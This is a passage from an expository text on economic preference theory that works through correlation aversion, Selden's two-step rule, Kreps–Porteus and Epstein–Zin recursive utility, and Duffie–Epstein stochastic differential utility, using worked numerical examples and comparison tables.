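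Now apply Kihlstrom and Mirman's repair with φ equal to the square root. Programme A has an expected utility of

$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt2+\sqrt4\right)\approx1.707$$

and B has

$$\tfrac14\left(\sqrt2+\sqrt3+\sqrt3+\sqrt4\right)\approx1.720$$

Squaring these numbers gives the sure sum of utilities equivalent to each programme, 2.914 for A and 2.957 for B. A is therefore as good as consuming 2.12 in each period, and B is as good as consuming 2.19. Under the additive model, both are equivalent to 2.25 in each period.

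Programme C still ties with B at 2.957, because expected utility depends only on the probabilities of complete consumption streams, and these probabilities are the same in B and C. No choice of φ can therefore break the tie, but recursive utility can.

### Correlation aversion

The preference for B over A is an example of correlation aversion: a person wants good and bad outcomes at different dates to offset one another rather than come together. Epstein and Tanny (1980), in *Increasing Generalized Correlation*, made the idea exact. Take any gamble over two periods and move a little probability away from the mixed outcomes (low then high, and high then low) and towards the matching ones, keeping the odds within each period the same. Moving a quarter from each of the mixed outcomes in B produces A. A person is correlation averse if every such move makes them worse off. For a utility function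 U over the two periods, this means that

$$U(x_1,x_2)+U(y_1,y_2)<U(x_1,y_2)+U(y_1,x_2)$$

whenever x₁ is greater than y₁ and x₂ is greater than y₂. In the example, the left side is √4 + √2, or about 3.41, and the right side is 2√3, or about 3.46.

Richard had already studied the same attitude in 1975, in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, as a kind of risk aversion that exists only when utility depends on more than one thing. If U is smooth, the test is whether an extra unit of consumption in one period is worth less when consumption in the other period is higher:

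$$\frac{\partial^2U}{\partial c_1\,\partial c_2}<0$$

In the additive model this derivative is zero. The converse is also true, as Epstein and Tanny note: only additive utility makes a person indifferent to every such move. To see why, replace the inequality above with an equality and hold y₁ and y₂ fixed. Then

$$U(x_1,x_2)=U(x_1,y_2)+U(y_1,x_2)-U(y_1,y_2)$$

which is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. So to use an additive model is to assume that people do not care whether their bad years come together. Ruth, who wants the highest average satisfaction, really does not care. She may be very averse to risk within a year, but she would give up nothing to have good years offset bad ones. For Omar, who regards a dollar in one year as a perfect substitute for a dollar in another, correlation aversion is simply aversion to risk in the total.

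None of this requires giving up the vNM axioms. They apply to gambles over whole streams of consumption, and they leave open how the utility of a stream depends on its parts. Additivity over time is a further assumption, and it is the one that ties γ to 1/ψ. De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium control theory for Kihlstrom–Mirman preferences in continuous time*, give a common version of the repaired model in which the two are separate constants. In the notation used here, utility is

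$$E\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T}\beta^t c_t^{\,1-1/\psi}\right)^{\frac{1-\gamma}{1-1/\psi}}\right]$$

where γ now measures aversion to gambles that scale the entire stream up or down. If γ = 1/ψ, the outer exponent is 1 and the additive model returns. The person is correlation averse exactly when γ is greater than 1/ψ. In the example with square roots, 1/ψ is 1/2 and γ is 3/4.

### The price of the repair

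The repaired model has a drawback when plans cover more than one year, because it makes a person's attitude to next year's risk depend on what he has already consumed. Suppose Omar ranks two-year plans by the expected logarithm of his total consumption. He is certain to consume $50,000 this year and faces the toss next year. His total will be $70,000 or $130,000, which is as good to him as a sure total of about $95,400, so he values the toss at about $45,400. If he were consuming only $10,000 this year, he would value the same toss at about $42,000.

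Some dependence of this kind is reasonable, since someone who has already had one good year may feel able to risk a bad one. The trouble is that, with discounting, a small change in consumption long ago affects a person's present caution more than the same change last year, as Epstein points out. This happens because past consumption matters only through the lifetime sum, in which the earliest years have the greatest weight. With β = 0.96 and steady consumption, what a sixty-year-old consumed at twenty would affect their attitude to risk almost five times as much as what they consumed at fifty-nine.

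Choices do not depend on past consumption if φ(S) = −e^(−kS), where S is the lifetime sum and k is a positive constant, because the past then only multiplies expected utility by a positive number. But discounting also shrinks the utility that is still to come. After forty years with β = 0.96, the person would treat the same gamble over their remaining years as if k were about a fifth of its original size, so they would be less averse to risk simply because time had passed.

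Alternatively, Omar could ignore the past and judge each year's prospects afresh. Next year he would value the toss at $40,000, as he did when he considered that year alone. Suppose that next year he can exchange the toss for a sure $43,000. This year he plans to keep the toss, because he values it at $45,400, but next year he will exchange it. He will have learned nothing in between, and he could have predicted the reversal.

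Economists have ways of dealing with such reversals. In 1956 Robert Strotz distinguished people who bind themselves to their first plan, people who do not foresee the conflict, and people who choose the best plan they will actually follow. Kihlstrom applied the third approach to the repaired model in 2009, and De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues extended it to continuous time. In their example of saving and investing, the share held in risky assets is constant, as in the standard model, and consumption over the life cycle is similar to that under recursive utility. The repaired model is therefore usable, but it replaces the simple problem of choosing the best plan with a game between a person and their later selves.

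### Discounting that depends on consumption

Another way to drop additivity avoids both problems. In 1968 Hirofumi Uzawa proposed a model without risk in which the discount rate depends on consumption, and Epstein extended it to gambles in 1983. Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, writes the general form as

$$V=E\left[u(c_0)+b(c_0)u(c_1)+b(c_0)b(c_1)u(c_2)+\dots\right]$$

where b(c) is the discount factor applied after a period in which consumption is c. If b is the same at every level of consumption, this is the additive model. Otherwise past consumption changes the weight on the future as a whole but not the ranking of possible futures, so plans remain consistent. Economists have used the model mainly to study small open economies, often assuming that people become less patient as they consume more.

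Under that assumption, the model can also produce correlation aversion. If b is 0.9 after low consumption and 0.8 after high consumption, programme A has an expected utility of 2.75 and programme B has 2.775. High consumption in the first period lowers the weight on the second, so high consumption in the second period is worth more if consumption in the first was low.

It may seem that Uzawa's model therefore separates risk aversion from satiation, but Duffie and Epstein say that the two remain indistinguishable within it. Suppose that two people both fit the model and rank all sure paths alike. The second person's utility must then be some rising function φ of the first person's. Let w be the first person's utility from the next period onwards. For both people to fit the model, there must be functions û and b̂ such that

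$$\varphi\big(u(c)+b(c)w\big)=\hat u(c)+\hat b(c)\,\varphi(w)$$

for every c and w. Differentiate once and then again with respect to w, and divide the second result by the first:

$$b(c)\,\frac{\varphi''(u(c)+b(c)w)}{\varphi'(u(c)+b(c)w)}=\frac{\varphi''(w)}{\varphi'(w)}$$

If consumption stays at c forever, utility is the same in every period, so w = u(c) + b(c)w. The two fractions are then equal. Since b(c) is less than 1, both must be zero, so φ″ is zero. This holds for every constant level of consumption, so φ is a straight line and the two people also rank all gambles alike. In Uzawa's model, then, how a person ranks sure paths determines their attitude to every risk.

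Epstein gives a more general version of this argument, in which tastes may also depend on past consumption. He concludes that separating risk aversion from satiation in a way that is useful for studying saving and asset prices probably requires abandoning expected utility over consumption streams. He grants that his arguments do not rule out such a separation under expected utility in every setting that involves time.

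## The first models that separate the two, 1978 to 1990

Two papers in the 1978 volume of *Econometrica* abandoned expected utility over consumption streams, for different reasons. Larry Selden wanted to describe a person's attitude to risk separately from their attitude to uneven consumption. David Kreps and Evan Porteus wanted to allow for people who care when they learn how a gamble came out. About ten years later, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, and separately Philippe Weil, used Kreps and Porteus's method to achieve Selden's aim.

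### Selden's two steps

Selden (1978), in *A New Representation of Preferences over "Certain x Uncertain" Consumption Pairs*, considered plans in which this year's consumption is certain and next year's is a gamble. He evaluated them in two steps. First replace the gamble by its certainty equivalent, using a vNM function g that applies only to next year's consumption. Then rank the resulting sure plan with a utility function U for sure consumption in both years:

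$$\hat c_2=g^{-1}\big(E[g(c_2)]\big),\qquad \text{utility}=U(c_1,\hat c_2)$$

Here g⁻¹ converts expected utility back into dollars. Selden called this the ordinal certainty equivalent representation, because U only has to rank sure plans correctly.

In this model g determines γ and U determines ψ, so an economist can change one without the other. Clara strongly dislikes ups and downs from year to year but is fairly relaxed about a bet, so she has g(c) = √c and U = −1/c₁ − 1/c₂. Suppose she is sure of $40,000 this year and faces the toss between $20,000 and $80,000 next year. She values the toss at $45,000, so the plan is as good as $40,000 followed by $45,000, or about $42,400 in both years. Omar has a logarithmic g, and his U adds up the dollars of the two years. He values the toss at $40,000, so the plan is as good to him as $40,000 in both years.

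The separation also helps explain how risk affects saving. Suppose Clara has $100,000 to spread over two years, and a saved dollar returns a dollar. She saves half. Now let each saved dollar return either 40 cents or $1.60, with equal chances. Clara values this risky return the same as a sure return of 90 cents, so she raises her saving to about $51,300 to protect next year's standard of living. Someone with the same γ of 1/2 but with ψ = 2 would cut saving to about $47,400, because saving has become a worse bargain. In general, as Kubler and colleagues explain, greater risk raises saving under the same condition on ψ as a lower sure return does, and γ determines how much the risk lowers the certainty equivalent of the return.

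Expected utility over two-year plans is a special case of Selden's rule that requires an extra condition, which Rossman and Selden (1978) identified in *Time Preferences, Conditional Risk Preferences, and Two-Period Cardinal Utility* and called coherence. Suppose Clara's income this year falls from $40,000 to $32,000, and each possible income next year rises just enough to make each two-year outcome as good to her as before. The toss between $20,000 and $80,000 becomes one between about $22,900 and $160,000, and the sure $45,000 that she valued equally becomes about $62,600. Under expected utility she would still be indifferent between the toss and the sure amount, since the utility of every outcome is unchanged. But if her g stays the same, she values the new toss at about $76,000, so no vNM function over two-year plans can describe her.

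Rossman and Selden also showed that insisting on such a function can make a cautious person willing to pay to take risks when this year's consumption rises slightly. In their example, ψ = 1/3, and γ is assumed to be 2 for next year's gambles when this year's consumption is 10,000. If expected utility is to hold over both years, raising this year's consumption by 10% changes γ from 2 to below −4 when next year's consumption is around 22,400.

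### Kreps and Porteus: working backwards

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, started from the timing of news. Early news is often useful, since someone who knows next year's salary can save accordingly. Kreps and Porteus allowed people to care about timing even when the news changes nothing they do. Epstein's examples are a nervous person who dislikes living with risk and someone who would rather put off the news and go on hoping. Such preferences are hard to observe in markets, because people there also want early news for planning.

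Expected utility over whole streams leaves no room for these preferences, which is why programmes B and C tied even in Kihlstrom and Mirman's repaired model. Kreps and Porteus instead treated two gambles with the same prizes and odds as different if they resolve at different times, and took expectations one date at a time. Write Jₜ for utility from date t onwards. Then

$$J_t=W\big(c_t,\;E_t[J_{t+1}]\big)$$

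where W rises with both present consumption and expected future utility. To evaluate a plan, start at the last date, when utility depends only on that date's consumption. Then step back one date, take the expectation given what the person will know by then, and use W to combine it with consumption at that date. Repeat until the present. Plans made this way are consistent. If two plans differ only in what follows some future event, the person prefers the same one before and after the event.

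When W(c, x) = u(c) + βx, the recursion gives the additive model, and Uzawa's model replaces β with b(c). In both, W is a straight line in x, the expected future utility. If W is curved in x, the person cares about timing. Suppose today's consumption is c whatever happens, and future utility will be either x or y, with equal chances. If the person learns which only after today's consumption, utility is

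$$W\left(c,\tfrac{x+y}{2}\right)$$

and if the news comes first, utility before the news is

$$\tfrac12W(c,x)+\tfrac12W(c,y)$$

Early news is better if W curves upwards in its second argument, and late news is better if W curves downwards.

### The Epstein–Zin and Weil formula

Kreps and Porteus left the form of W open. Epstein and Zin in 1989, and Weil (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility in Macroeconomics*, chose a form in which γ and ψ are separate constants, and extended it to an infinite future. In the version that Backus, Routledge and Zin (2004), in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, give, with the notation changed to γ and ψ, it is

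$$V_t=\left[(1-\beta)\,c_t^{\,1-1/\psi}+\beta\,m_t^{\,1-1/\psi}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-1/\psi}},\qquad m_t=\left(E_t\left[V_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma}\right]\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

Logarithms replace the powers when γ or ψ is 1. The second equation reduces the uncertain utility from tomorrow on to a certainty equivalent, m. The first combines m with today's consumption, using a constant elasticity of substitution. If consumption is certain to stay at c forever, V equals c, so V is the level of steady consumption that is as good as the plan.

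The certainty equivalent of a sure amount is that amount, so γ has no effect on how a person ranks sure plans. Raising γ lowers m for every real gamble, so the person turns down more gambles in favour of sure plans. Changing γ alone therefore gives the comparison of risk aversion that Kihlstrom and Mirman asked for.

The additive model returns when γ = 1/ψ. All the exponents then match, and raising both sides of the first equation to the power 1 − γ gives

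$$V_t^{\,1-\gamma}=(1-\beta)\,c_t^{\,1-\gamma}+\beta\,E_t\left[V_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma}\right]$$

Substitute the same expression for next period's V, then for the one after, and so on. The result is

$$V_t^{\,1-\gamma}=(1-\beta)\,E_t\left[\sum_{s=0}^{\infty}\beta^s c_{t+s}^{\,1-\gamma}\right]$$

Dividing by (1 − β)(1 − γ) turns the right side into the expected discounted sum of the usual power utility.

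If γ and 1/ψ differ, the person cares about timing. To see in which direction, put the formula into Kreps and Porteus's form by setting J = V^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), and let x stand for the expected value of next period's J. Write q for (1 − 1/ψ)/(1 − γ), k for (1 − β)c^(1−1/ψ), and z for (1 − γ)x, which is always positive. The slope of W in x is

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x}=\beta\left(\beta+k\,z^{-q}\right)^{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

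Differentiating once more gives

$$\frac{\partial^2W}{\partial x^2}=\left(\gamma-\frac1\psi\right)\beta\,k\,z^{-q-1}\left(\beta+k\,z^{-q}\right)^{\frac{1-2q}{q}}$$

Everything after the first bracket is positive, so W curves upwards, and the person prefers early resolution, exactly when γ is greater than 1/ψ. When γ is less than 1/ψ, the person prefers late resolution.

In a related model by Weil, people save against an uncertain income because they are averse to risk, not because they dislike uneven consumption. The additive model cannot be used to separate these two causes. Backus and colleagues present Weil's model with an exponential certainty equivalent, which keeps the mathematics simple, and with income that varies independently from year to year. The risk then lowers consumption by as much as a permanent cut in income would, and the size of that cut is proportional to the coefficient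 of risk aversion. If the coefficient is zero, the risk causes no extra saving, however much the person dislikes uneven consumption.

Epstein and Zin also allowed certainty equivalents that do not come from expected utility. Epstein illustrates their advantage with a person who has $75,000. With γ = 2, this person would pay only 83 cents to avoid a coin toss for $250. With γ = 30, they would pay a more believable $12.48, but they would also pay almost $23,800 to avoid a toss for $25,000. With a certainty equivalent that gives extra weight to disappointing results, they can be willing to pay $22.50 to avoid the small toss and about $6,400 to avoid the large one. Replacing m with this certainty equivalent does not change how the person ranks sure plans.

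### The coin programmes, valued recursively

The recursion can now break the tie between programmes B and C, in which separate tosses set consumption at 1 or 4 in each of two periods. In C, the person learns each result only when its period comes. Utility is still u(c) = √c with no discounting, and the certainty equivalent of future utility is the square of the expected square root. This gives ψ = 2 and, because the square root of √c is c^(1/4), γ = 0.75. Since γ is greater than 1/ψ = 1/2, the person should prefer early news.

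For C, begin with the second period, whose utility will be 1 or 2. Before its toss, the certainty equivalent is

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt1+\sqrt2}{2}\right)^2\approx1.457$$

Now step back to the first period. Once the person knows the first result, utility is 1 + 1.457 = 2.457 if consumption is low and 2 + 1.457 = 3.457 if it is high. Before the first toss, programme C is therefore worth

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{2.457}+\sqrt{3.457}}{2}\right)^2\approx2.936$$

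In programmes A and B all the news comes at the start, so we take a single certainty equivalent over the possible totals. This is the same calculation as in Kihlstrom and Mirman's repair, which gave 2.957 for B and 2.914 for A.

The news arrives at the same time in A and B, so the gap of 0.043 between them comes from correlation. B and C offer the same streams with the same probabilities, so the gap of 0.021 between them comes from the timing of the news. C beats A by only 0.022 because the late news cancels about half the benefit of spreading the risk over two tosses.

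B is better than C because of when the person adds the first period's utility. In B they judge the second toss as part of a total between 2 and 4, while in C they judge it alone, as a gamble between 1 and 2. Under a square root, a one-unit difference matters more when the amounts are small.

Other models give different rankings:

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Kihlstrom and Mirman's repair, φ = square root | 2.914 | 2.957 | 2.957 |
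| Selden's rule, γ = 0.75 | 2.914 | 2.914 | 2.914 |
| Recursive, γ = 0.75 | 2.914 | 2.957 | 2.936 |
| Recursive, γ = 0.25 | 3.083 | 3.042 | 3.062 |

In the last row, γ is less than 1/ψ. The person now prefers to learn outcomes later and to have good periods come together, so their ranking of the programmes reverses.

The row for Selden's rule uses an extension to many periods that Selden and Stux proposed in 1978:

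$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\beta^t u(\hat c_t),\qquad \hat c_t=g^{-1}\big(E_0[g(c_t)]\big)$$

This formula replaces each period's consumption with its certainty equivalent, calculated at the start, and then adds utilities as if there were no risk. All three programmes offer an even chance of 1 or 4 in each period, which is worth a sure 2.12, so the formula ranks them equally. Selden and Stux's formula therefore separates γ from ψ but cannot represent correlation aversion, a preference Duffie and Epstein thought reasonable.

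### What each construction gives up

A more serious problem with Selden and Stux's formula is that people who follow it generally change their plans. Suppose a coin toss today decides Omar's income for the next two years. Heads gives him $80,000 in both years. Tails gives him a choice between $20,000 in both years and $10,000 followed by $32,000. Before the toss, he plans to choose the level income if the coin lands tails. Each year then offers an even chance of $20,000 or $80,000, which he values at $40,000, for a total of $80,000. He would value the years at about $28,300 and $50,600 with the uneven income, for a total of $78,900. But once the coin lands tails, no risk remains and Omar just adds up the dollars. He now prefers the uneven income because it totals $42,000 rather than $40,000.

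He could keep to his plan by continuing to use the certainty equivalents from before the toss, but his choice after tails would then depend on what heads would have paid. Epstein does not think this is irrational, because people feel disappointment or relief about what might have happened, but ruling it out makes a model much easier to use. The economists who applied the formula in the 1980s recalculated the certainty equivalents at each date and assumed that people never foresee their own changes of plan. Chew and Epstein showed that people with inconsistent preferences can still behave consistently.

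How much this inconsistency matters depends on the choices people face. Kubler and colleagues studied an investor whose utility functions have the constant-elasticity forms used above. The investor's plans under Selden and Stux's formula are consistent exactly when the certainty equivalent of the best portfolio's return at each date does not depend on past events. This holds, for example, if returns have the same distribution regardless of past events. The investor then makes the same choices as one with Epstein–Zin preferences. In a calibrated example where the condition fails and γ = 10, they estimate the welfare loss from inconsistency at about 1% for ψ between 0.5 and 0.75, and about 4% for ψ = 1.5. Though the inconsistency is a defect in the theory, it may often have little practical effect on saving and investment.

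The recursive models are consistent, but the Epstein–Zin formula has no separate parameter for attitudes to timing, because γ describes attitudes to risk and ψ describes attitudes to uneven consumption. Kreps and Porteus proved that someone who is indifferent to timing must be an expected-utility maximiser, which in the Epstein–Zin formula requires γ = 1/ψ. Omar, with γ = 1 and an infinite ψ, must therefore prefer early news, and Clara, whose γ and ψ are both 1/2, must prefer late news. Yet nothing about their attitudes to gambles or to uneven consumption suggests that either of them should care about timing. Kubler and colleagues report that Weil himself thought a model that separated all three attitudes would be better. In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2013) argue that economists should at least check how strong a preference about timing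 their choice of γ and ψ implies.

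## Duffie and Epstein's stochastic differential utility, 1992

Darrell Duffie of Stanford and Larry Epstein, then at Toronto, formulated recursive utility in continuous time, where people consume and receive news at every moment instead of once a year. Much of the theory of asset prices already used continuous time, and Duffie and Epstein found that it made their own results on prices sharper and simpler. They also wanted to fix a weakness in that theory. It seemed to allow almost any preferences, but they called this generality "somewhat illusory" because the theory applied preferences only at the starting date, so people with inconsistent preferences might later want to abandon their plans.

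### Brownian motion, drift and variance

Let V be a person's utility from the present onward, and suppose that news changes it. We can model the news as a fair coin toss at each short step of Δ years, where heads raises V by σᵥ√Δ and tails lowers it by the same amount. Each change has a variance of σᵥ²Δ, and there are 1/Δ tosses in a year, so the variance of the year's change is σᵥ² however short the steps are. As the steps shrink, the path of V approaches Brownian motion, which has no jumps but is jagged at every scale. Its changes over separate periods are independent and normally distributed.

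Write B for a Brownian motion with a variance of one per year. Utility may also have a trend, or drift, of μᵥ per year:

$$dV=\mu_v\,dt+\sigma_v\,dB$$

Here dt is a very short time and dB is the change in B over that time. The volatility σᵥ and the drift can both change as time passes and news arrives.

Ordinary calculus needs one correction. Take a curved function φ and average its value after one toss, leaving out the drift:

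$$\tfrac12\varphi(V+\sigma_v\sqrt\Delta)+\tfrac12\varphi(V-\sigma_v\sqrt\Delta)\approx\varphi(V)+\tfrac12\varphi''(V)\,\sigma_v^2\,\Delta$$

The last term is proportional to Δ, as a drift is, so it doesn't vanish when we add up the steps. The drift of φ(V) is therefore φ′μᵥ + ½φ″σᵥ². This is Itô's lemma, the only stochastic calculus we need below.

### From the recursion to the equation

Start with the Epstein–Zin formula, in which V combines present consumption with m, the certainty equivalent of utility from the next period on. Write ρ for 1 − 1/ψ and δ for the discount rate. Over a short period of length Δ, the discount factor is about 1 − δΔ, so

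$$V^{\rho}=\delta\Delta\,c^{\rho}+(1-\delta\Delta)\,m^{\rho}$$

When Δ is small, m is close to V, and we can rearrange this as

$$\frac{m-V}{\Delta}\approx-f(c,V),\qquad f(c,v)=\frac{\delta}{\rho}\,\frac{c^{\rho}-v^{\rho}}{v^{\rho-1}}$$

Duffie and Epstein defined recursive utility in general by this relation, in which the certainty equivalent of utility a moment from now differs from present utility at the rate −f(c, V). They allowed many other functions f and many kinds of certainty equivalent m, and called the pair (f, m) an aggregator.

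To turn the definition into an equation for V, we need to know how m treats a small risk. Suppose that m comes from expected utility with a function h, so that h(m) is the expected value of h(V) a moment later. By Itô's lemma, h(V) has a drift of h′μᵥ + ½h″σᵥ². Dividing by h′ converts this back into units of V:

$$\frac{m-V}{\Delta}\approx\mu_v+\tfrac12A(V)\,\sigma_v^2,\qquad A(v)=\frac{h''(v)}{h'(v)}$$

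Setting the two expressions for (m − V)/Δ equal gives the drift of utility, and with it the equation that defines stochastic differential utility:

$$dV=\left[-f(c,V)-\tfrac12A(V)\,\sigma_v^2\right]dt+\sigma_v\,dB$$

Duffie and Epstein's name for A is the variance multiplier. In the Epstein–Zin case, A(v) = −γ/v.

The term −f is easiest to understand when V is the constant level of consumption that is as good as the plan. If c equals V, f is zero and V doesn't change. If c is greater than V, the person is consuming more than the plan is worth on average, so the rest of the plan must be worth less and V falls, as a bank balance falls when withdrawals exceed the interest.

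The term −½Aσᵥ² compensates for risk. When m is averse to risk, A is negative and the term is positive, so future utility has to be higher on average than it would be without risk. Similarly, a risky share must offer a higher expected return than a safe loan for an investor to find them equally good. Skiadas (2008), in *Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Risk Aversion*, traces the term to Arrow and Pratt's analysis of small gambles, in which the premium is half the variance times risk aversion. Every Brownian risk is small over a very short time, so their approximation becomes exact.

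The equation runs backwards from a final date T, when V is zero or equals the value of a bequest. The consumption plan and the final value together determine V and σᵥ. If the plan involves no risk, σᵥ is zero and A has no effect, so preferences over sure paths, including ψ, depend only on f.

### The additive, Uzawa and Kreps–Porteus cases

If f(c, v) = u(c) − δv and A = 0, the solution is the additive model's expected discounted utility. To measure the same preferences in units of steady consumption, use

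$$f(c,v)=\delta\,\frac{u(c)-u(v)}{u'(v)},\qquad A(v)=\frac{u''(v)}{u'(v)}$$

Here the problem with the additive model is easy to see, because one function u determines both f and A.

In Uzawa's model, f(c, v) = u(c) − δ(c)v, and A is again zero. Duffie and Epstein point out that keeping this f and choosing another A changes only the person's risk attitudes, but the person then no longer maximises expected utility over consumption streams.

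Their Kreps–Porteus case combines the f derived above with A(v) = −γ/v. It is the continuous-time limit of Epstein–Zin preferences, and reduces to the additive model when γ = 1/ψ. Ruth, Omar and Clara all fit it:

| | γ | ψ | f(c, v) | A(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 1 | δv ln(c/v) | −1/v |
| Omar | 1 | infinite | δ(c − v) | −1/v |
| Clara | 1/2 | 1/2 | δv(1 − v/c) | −1/(2v) |

Ruth and Omar have the same A and differ only in f. Omar's f is linear in consumption because an extra dollar is worth the same to him however much he consumes.

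As in discrete time, someone with Kreps–Porteus utility is indifferent between coin programmes A and B, and between B and C, only when γ = 1/ψ. The preference about when news arrives therefore remains in continuous time, and Duffie and Epstein said they had nothing to add on that subject.

### Changing the scale of utility

Only the ranking of plans matters, so we can measure utility on any rising scale. One scale makes the risk term disappear. Let J = φ(V), where φ satisfies

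$$\varphi''(v)=A(v)\,\varphi'(v)$$

By Itô's lemma, the drift of J is φ′ times the drift of V, plus ½φ″σᵥ². The extra term exactly cancels the one that contains A, leaving a drift of −φ′(V)f(c, V). If we write this as −f̄(c, J), utility solves

$$J_t=E_t\left[\int_t^T\bar f(c_s,J_s)\,ds\right]$$

For Epstein–Zin preferences, φ(v) = v^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), the same change of scale that put their formula into Kreps and Porteus's form.

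The person is still averse to risk, even though the equation now takes a plain average and A is zero. The additive model in its usual form also has A = 0, and Ruth still turns down the coin toss because u is curved. Similarly, a person with γ = 10 averages −1/(9V⁹), which falls steeply when V is low, so bad outcomes still count heavily.

The change of scale does hide the separation, because f̄ depends on both f and A. For Epstein–Zin preferences it is

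$$\bar f(c,J)=\frac{\delta}{\rho}\left[c^{\rho}z^{\,1-\rho/(1-\gamma)}-z\right],\qquad z=(1-\gamma)J$$

and changing γ changes the whole function. In their companion article, Duffie and Epstein therefore advise economists to choose f and A first, when each has a clear meaning, and to change the scale only when they need to solve a problem.

### Existence, consistency and the best plan

An equation in which utility depends on its own future values may have no solution, or several. Duffie and Epstein's Theorem 1 gives two conditions on f̄ that guarantee exactly one. There must be a constant k such that

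$$|\bar f(c,v)-\bar f(c,w)|\le k\,|v-w|$$

for every c, v and w. This Lipschitz condition limits how strongly utility can feed on itself. There must also be constants k₁ and k₂ such that

$$|\bar f(c,0)|\le k_1+k_2|c|$$

which stops f̄ from growing too fast with consumption. The theorem applies to plans with a finite final date and a finite average of squared consumption. It does not require Brownian news.

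The proof starts with any guess of the utility path, substitutes it into the right side of the integral equation, and uses the result as the next guess. After n rounds, the gap between the paths produced by two different first guesses is at most a fixed multiple of (kT)ⁿ/n! times the original gap, where T is the length of the plan. The factorial eventually outgrows the power, so all guesses lead to the same path. In the additive model, k is the discount rate. With a rate of 3% and a plan of fifty years, ten rounds shrink the gap by a factor of more than 30,000.

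The Kreps–Porteus case violates the Lipschitz condition unless it is additive, so the theorem does not cover the version that economists use most. For this case, Duffie and Epstein relied on Duffie and Lions's *PDE solutions of stochastic differential utility*, which uses partial differential equations.

When the theorem guarantees a solution, preferences are consistent over time, as in Kreps and Porteus's recursion, because utility today rises with utility next year. Past consumption does not affect these preferences, unlike in Kihlstrom and Mirman's repaired model.

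Consistency allows an economist to find the best plan one moment at a time. Let J(x, t) be the highest utility, on the scale without a risk term, that a person can reach from situation x at time t. The situation may include wealth and the state of the markets. The Bellman equation is

$$0=\max_c\left\{\mathcal D^cJ(x,t)+\bar f\big(c,J(x,t)\big)\right\}$$

where the first term is the expected rate of change of J if the person consumes c. In the additive model the second term is u(c) − δJ, so the general equation is hardly more complicated. On the original scale, it has an extra term of ½A times the variance of the best utility.

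As an example, take someone with Epstein–Zin preferences and a very distant horizon who keeps all their wealth in a fund with an average return of R and a volatility of σ. The solution is to spend a constant share of wealth each year:

$$\frac cW=\psi\delta+(1-\psi)\left(R-\frac{\gamma\sigma^2}{2}\right)$$

Suppose that R is 6%, σ is 16% and δ is 3%. With ψ = 1.5, raising γ from 2 to 4 increases spending from 2.8% of wealth to 4.1%. With ψ = 0.5, the same increase in γ cuts spending from 3.2% to 1.9%. Greater risk aversion makes the fund less attractive in both cases, but only a person with a low ψ responds by saving more. The additive model cannot isolate this effect of γ, because raising γ there also lowers ψ.

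### Changing risk aversion alone

Duffie and Epstein call one person more risk averse than another if the first prefers a sure path to a risky plan whenever the second does. Two people can be compared this way only if they rank sure paths alike, so on a common scale they must share f. Proposition 6 states that, under technical conditions similar to those of Theorem 1, a lower A means greater risk aversion when f is fixed and news is Brownian.

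We can show this by choosing the scale that makes the less averse person's A zero. The other person's A is then zero or negative. Both value every sure path equally, but the more averse person subtracts a penalty from any plan whose utility is volatile. So if the less averse person finds a risky plan no better than some sure path, the more averse person does too.

The proposition does not compare Ruth with Omar, even though they have the same A. A negative A means only that someone is more risk-averse than a person with the same f and A = 0. Since that person might like gambles, someone with a negative A might not prefer average consumption to a gamble.

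For this reason Duffie and Epstein claimed only "some degree of separation". They noted that f brings some "collateral risk attitudes" with it, which short-lived risks illustrate. Suppose Clara spends her income every month, and a new coin toss each month sets it at a yearly rate of $20,000 or $80,000. One month barely affects her lifetime prospects, so V hardly moves, σᵥ is close to zero and A hardly matters. She values this income at about $32,000 a year whether her γ is 1/2 or 10, the same as she values a sure income that alternates between the two rates. Omar values it at nearly $50,000, though he would value a single toss that set his income for life at only $40,000. An economist can therefore change A without changing f, but cannot remove f's effect on risky choices.

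### An example with growing consumption

Lasting risks give A much more to do. Suppose consumption grows at a mean rate of μ with volatility σ:

$$dc=\mu c\,dt+\sigma c\,dB$$

Scaling consumption up or down scales the whole future with it, so try V = kc for some constant k. Utility then has a drift of μkc and a volatility of σkc. Put these into the equation for V, with the Epstein–Zin f and A, and divide by kc:

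$$\mu=-\frac{\delta}{\rho}\left(k^{-\rho}-1\right)+\frac{\gamma\sigma^2}{2}$$

Solving for k gives

$$V=c\left[1-\frac{\rho}{\delta}\left(\mu-\frac{\gamma\sigma^2}{2}\right)\right]^{-1/\rho}$$

The risk lowers utility exactly as much as a cut of γσ²/2 in the growth rate would. With μ = 2%, σ = 3% and δ = 3%, the risky path is as good as sure growth of 1.91% a year if γ = 2, and 1.55% if γ = 10. When γ = 10, the 2% drift in the equation for utility therefore consists of 1.55% from −f and 0.45% in compensation for risk.

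The value of this growth depends on ψ. The table gives V as a multiple of present consumption.

| γ | ψ | Sure growth | Risky growth | Share of consumption the person would give up to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.13 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 2.4% |

With ψ = 1.5, someone who now consumes $50,000 finds the sure path as good as a steady $106,000, whatever the value of γ. The risky path is worth about $102,000 if γ = 2 and $88,000 if γ = 10.

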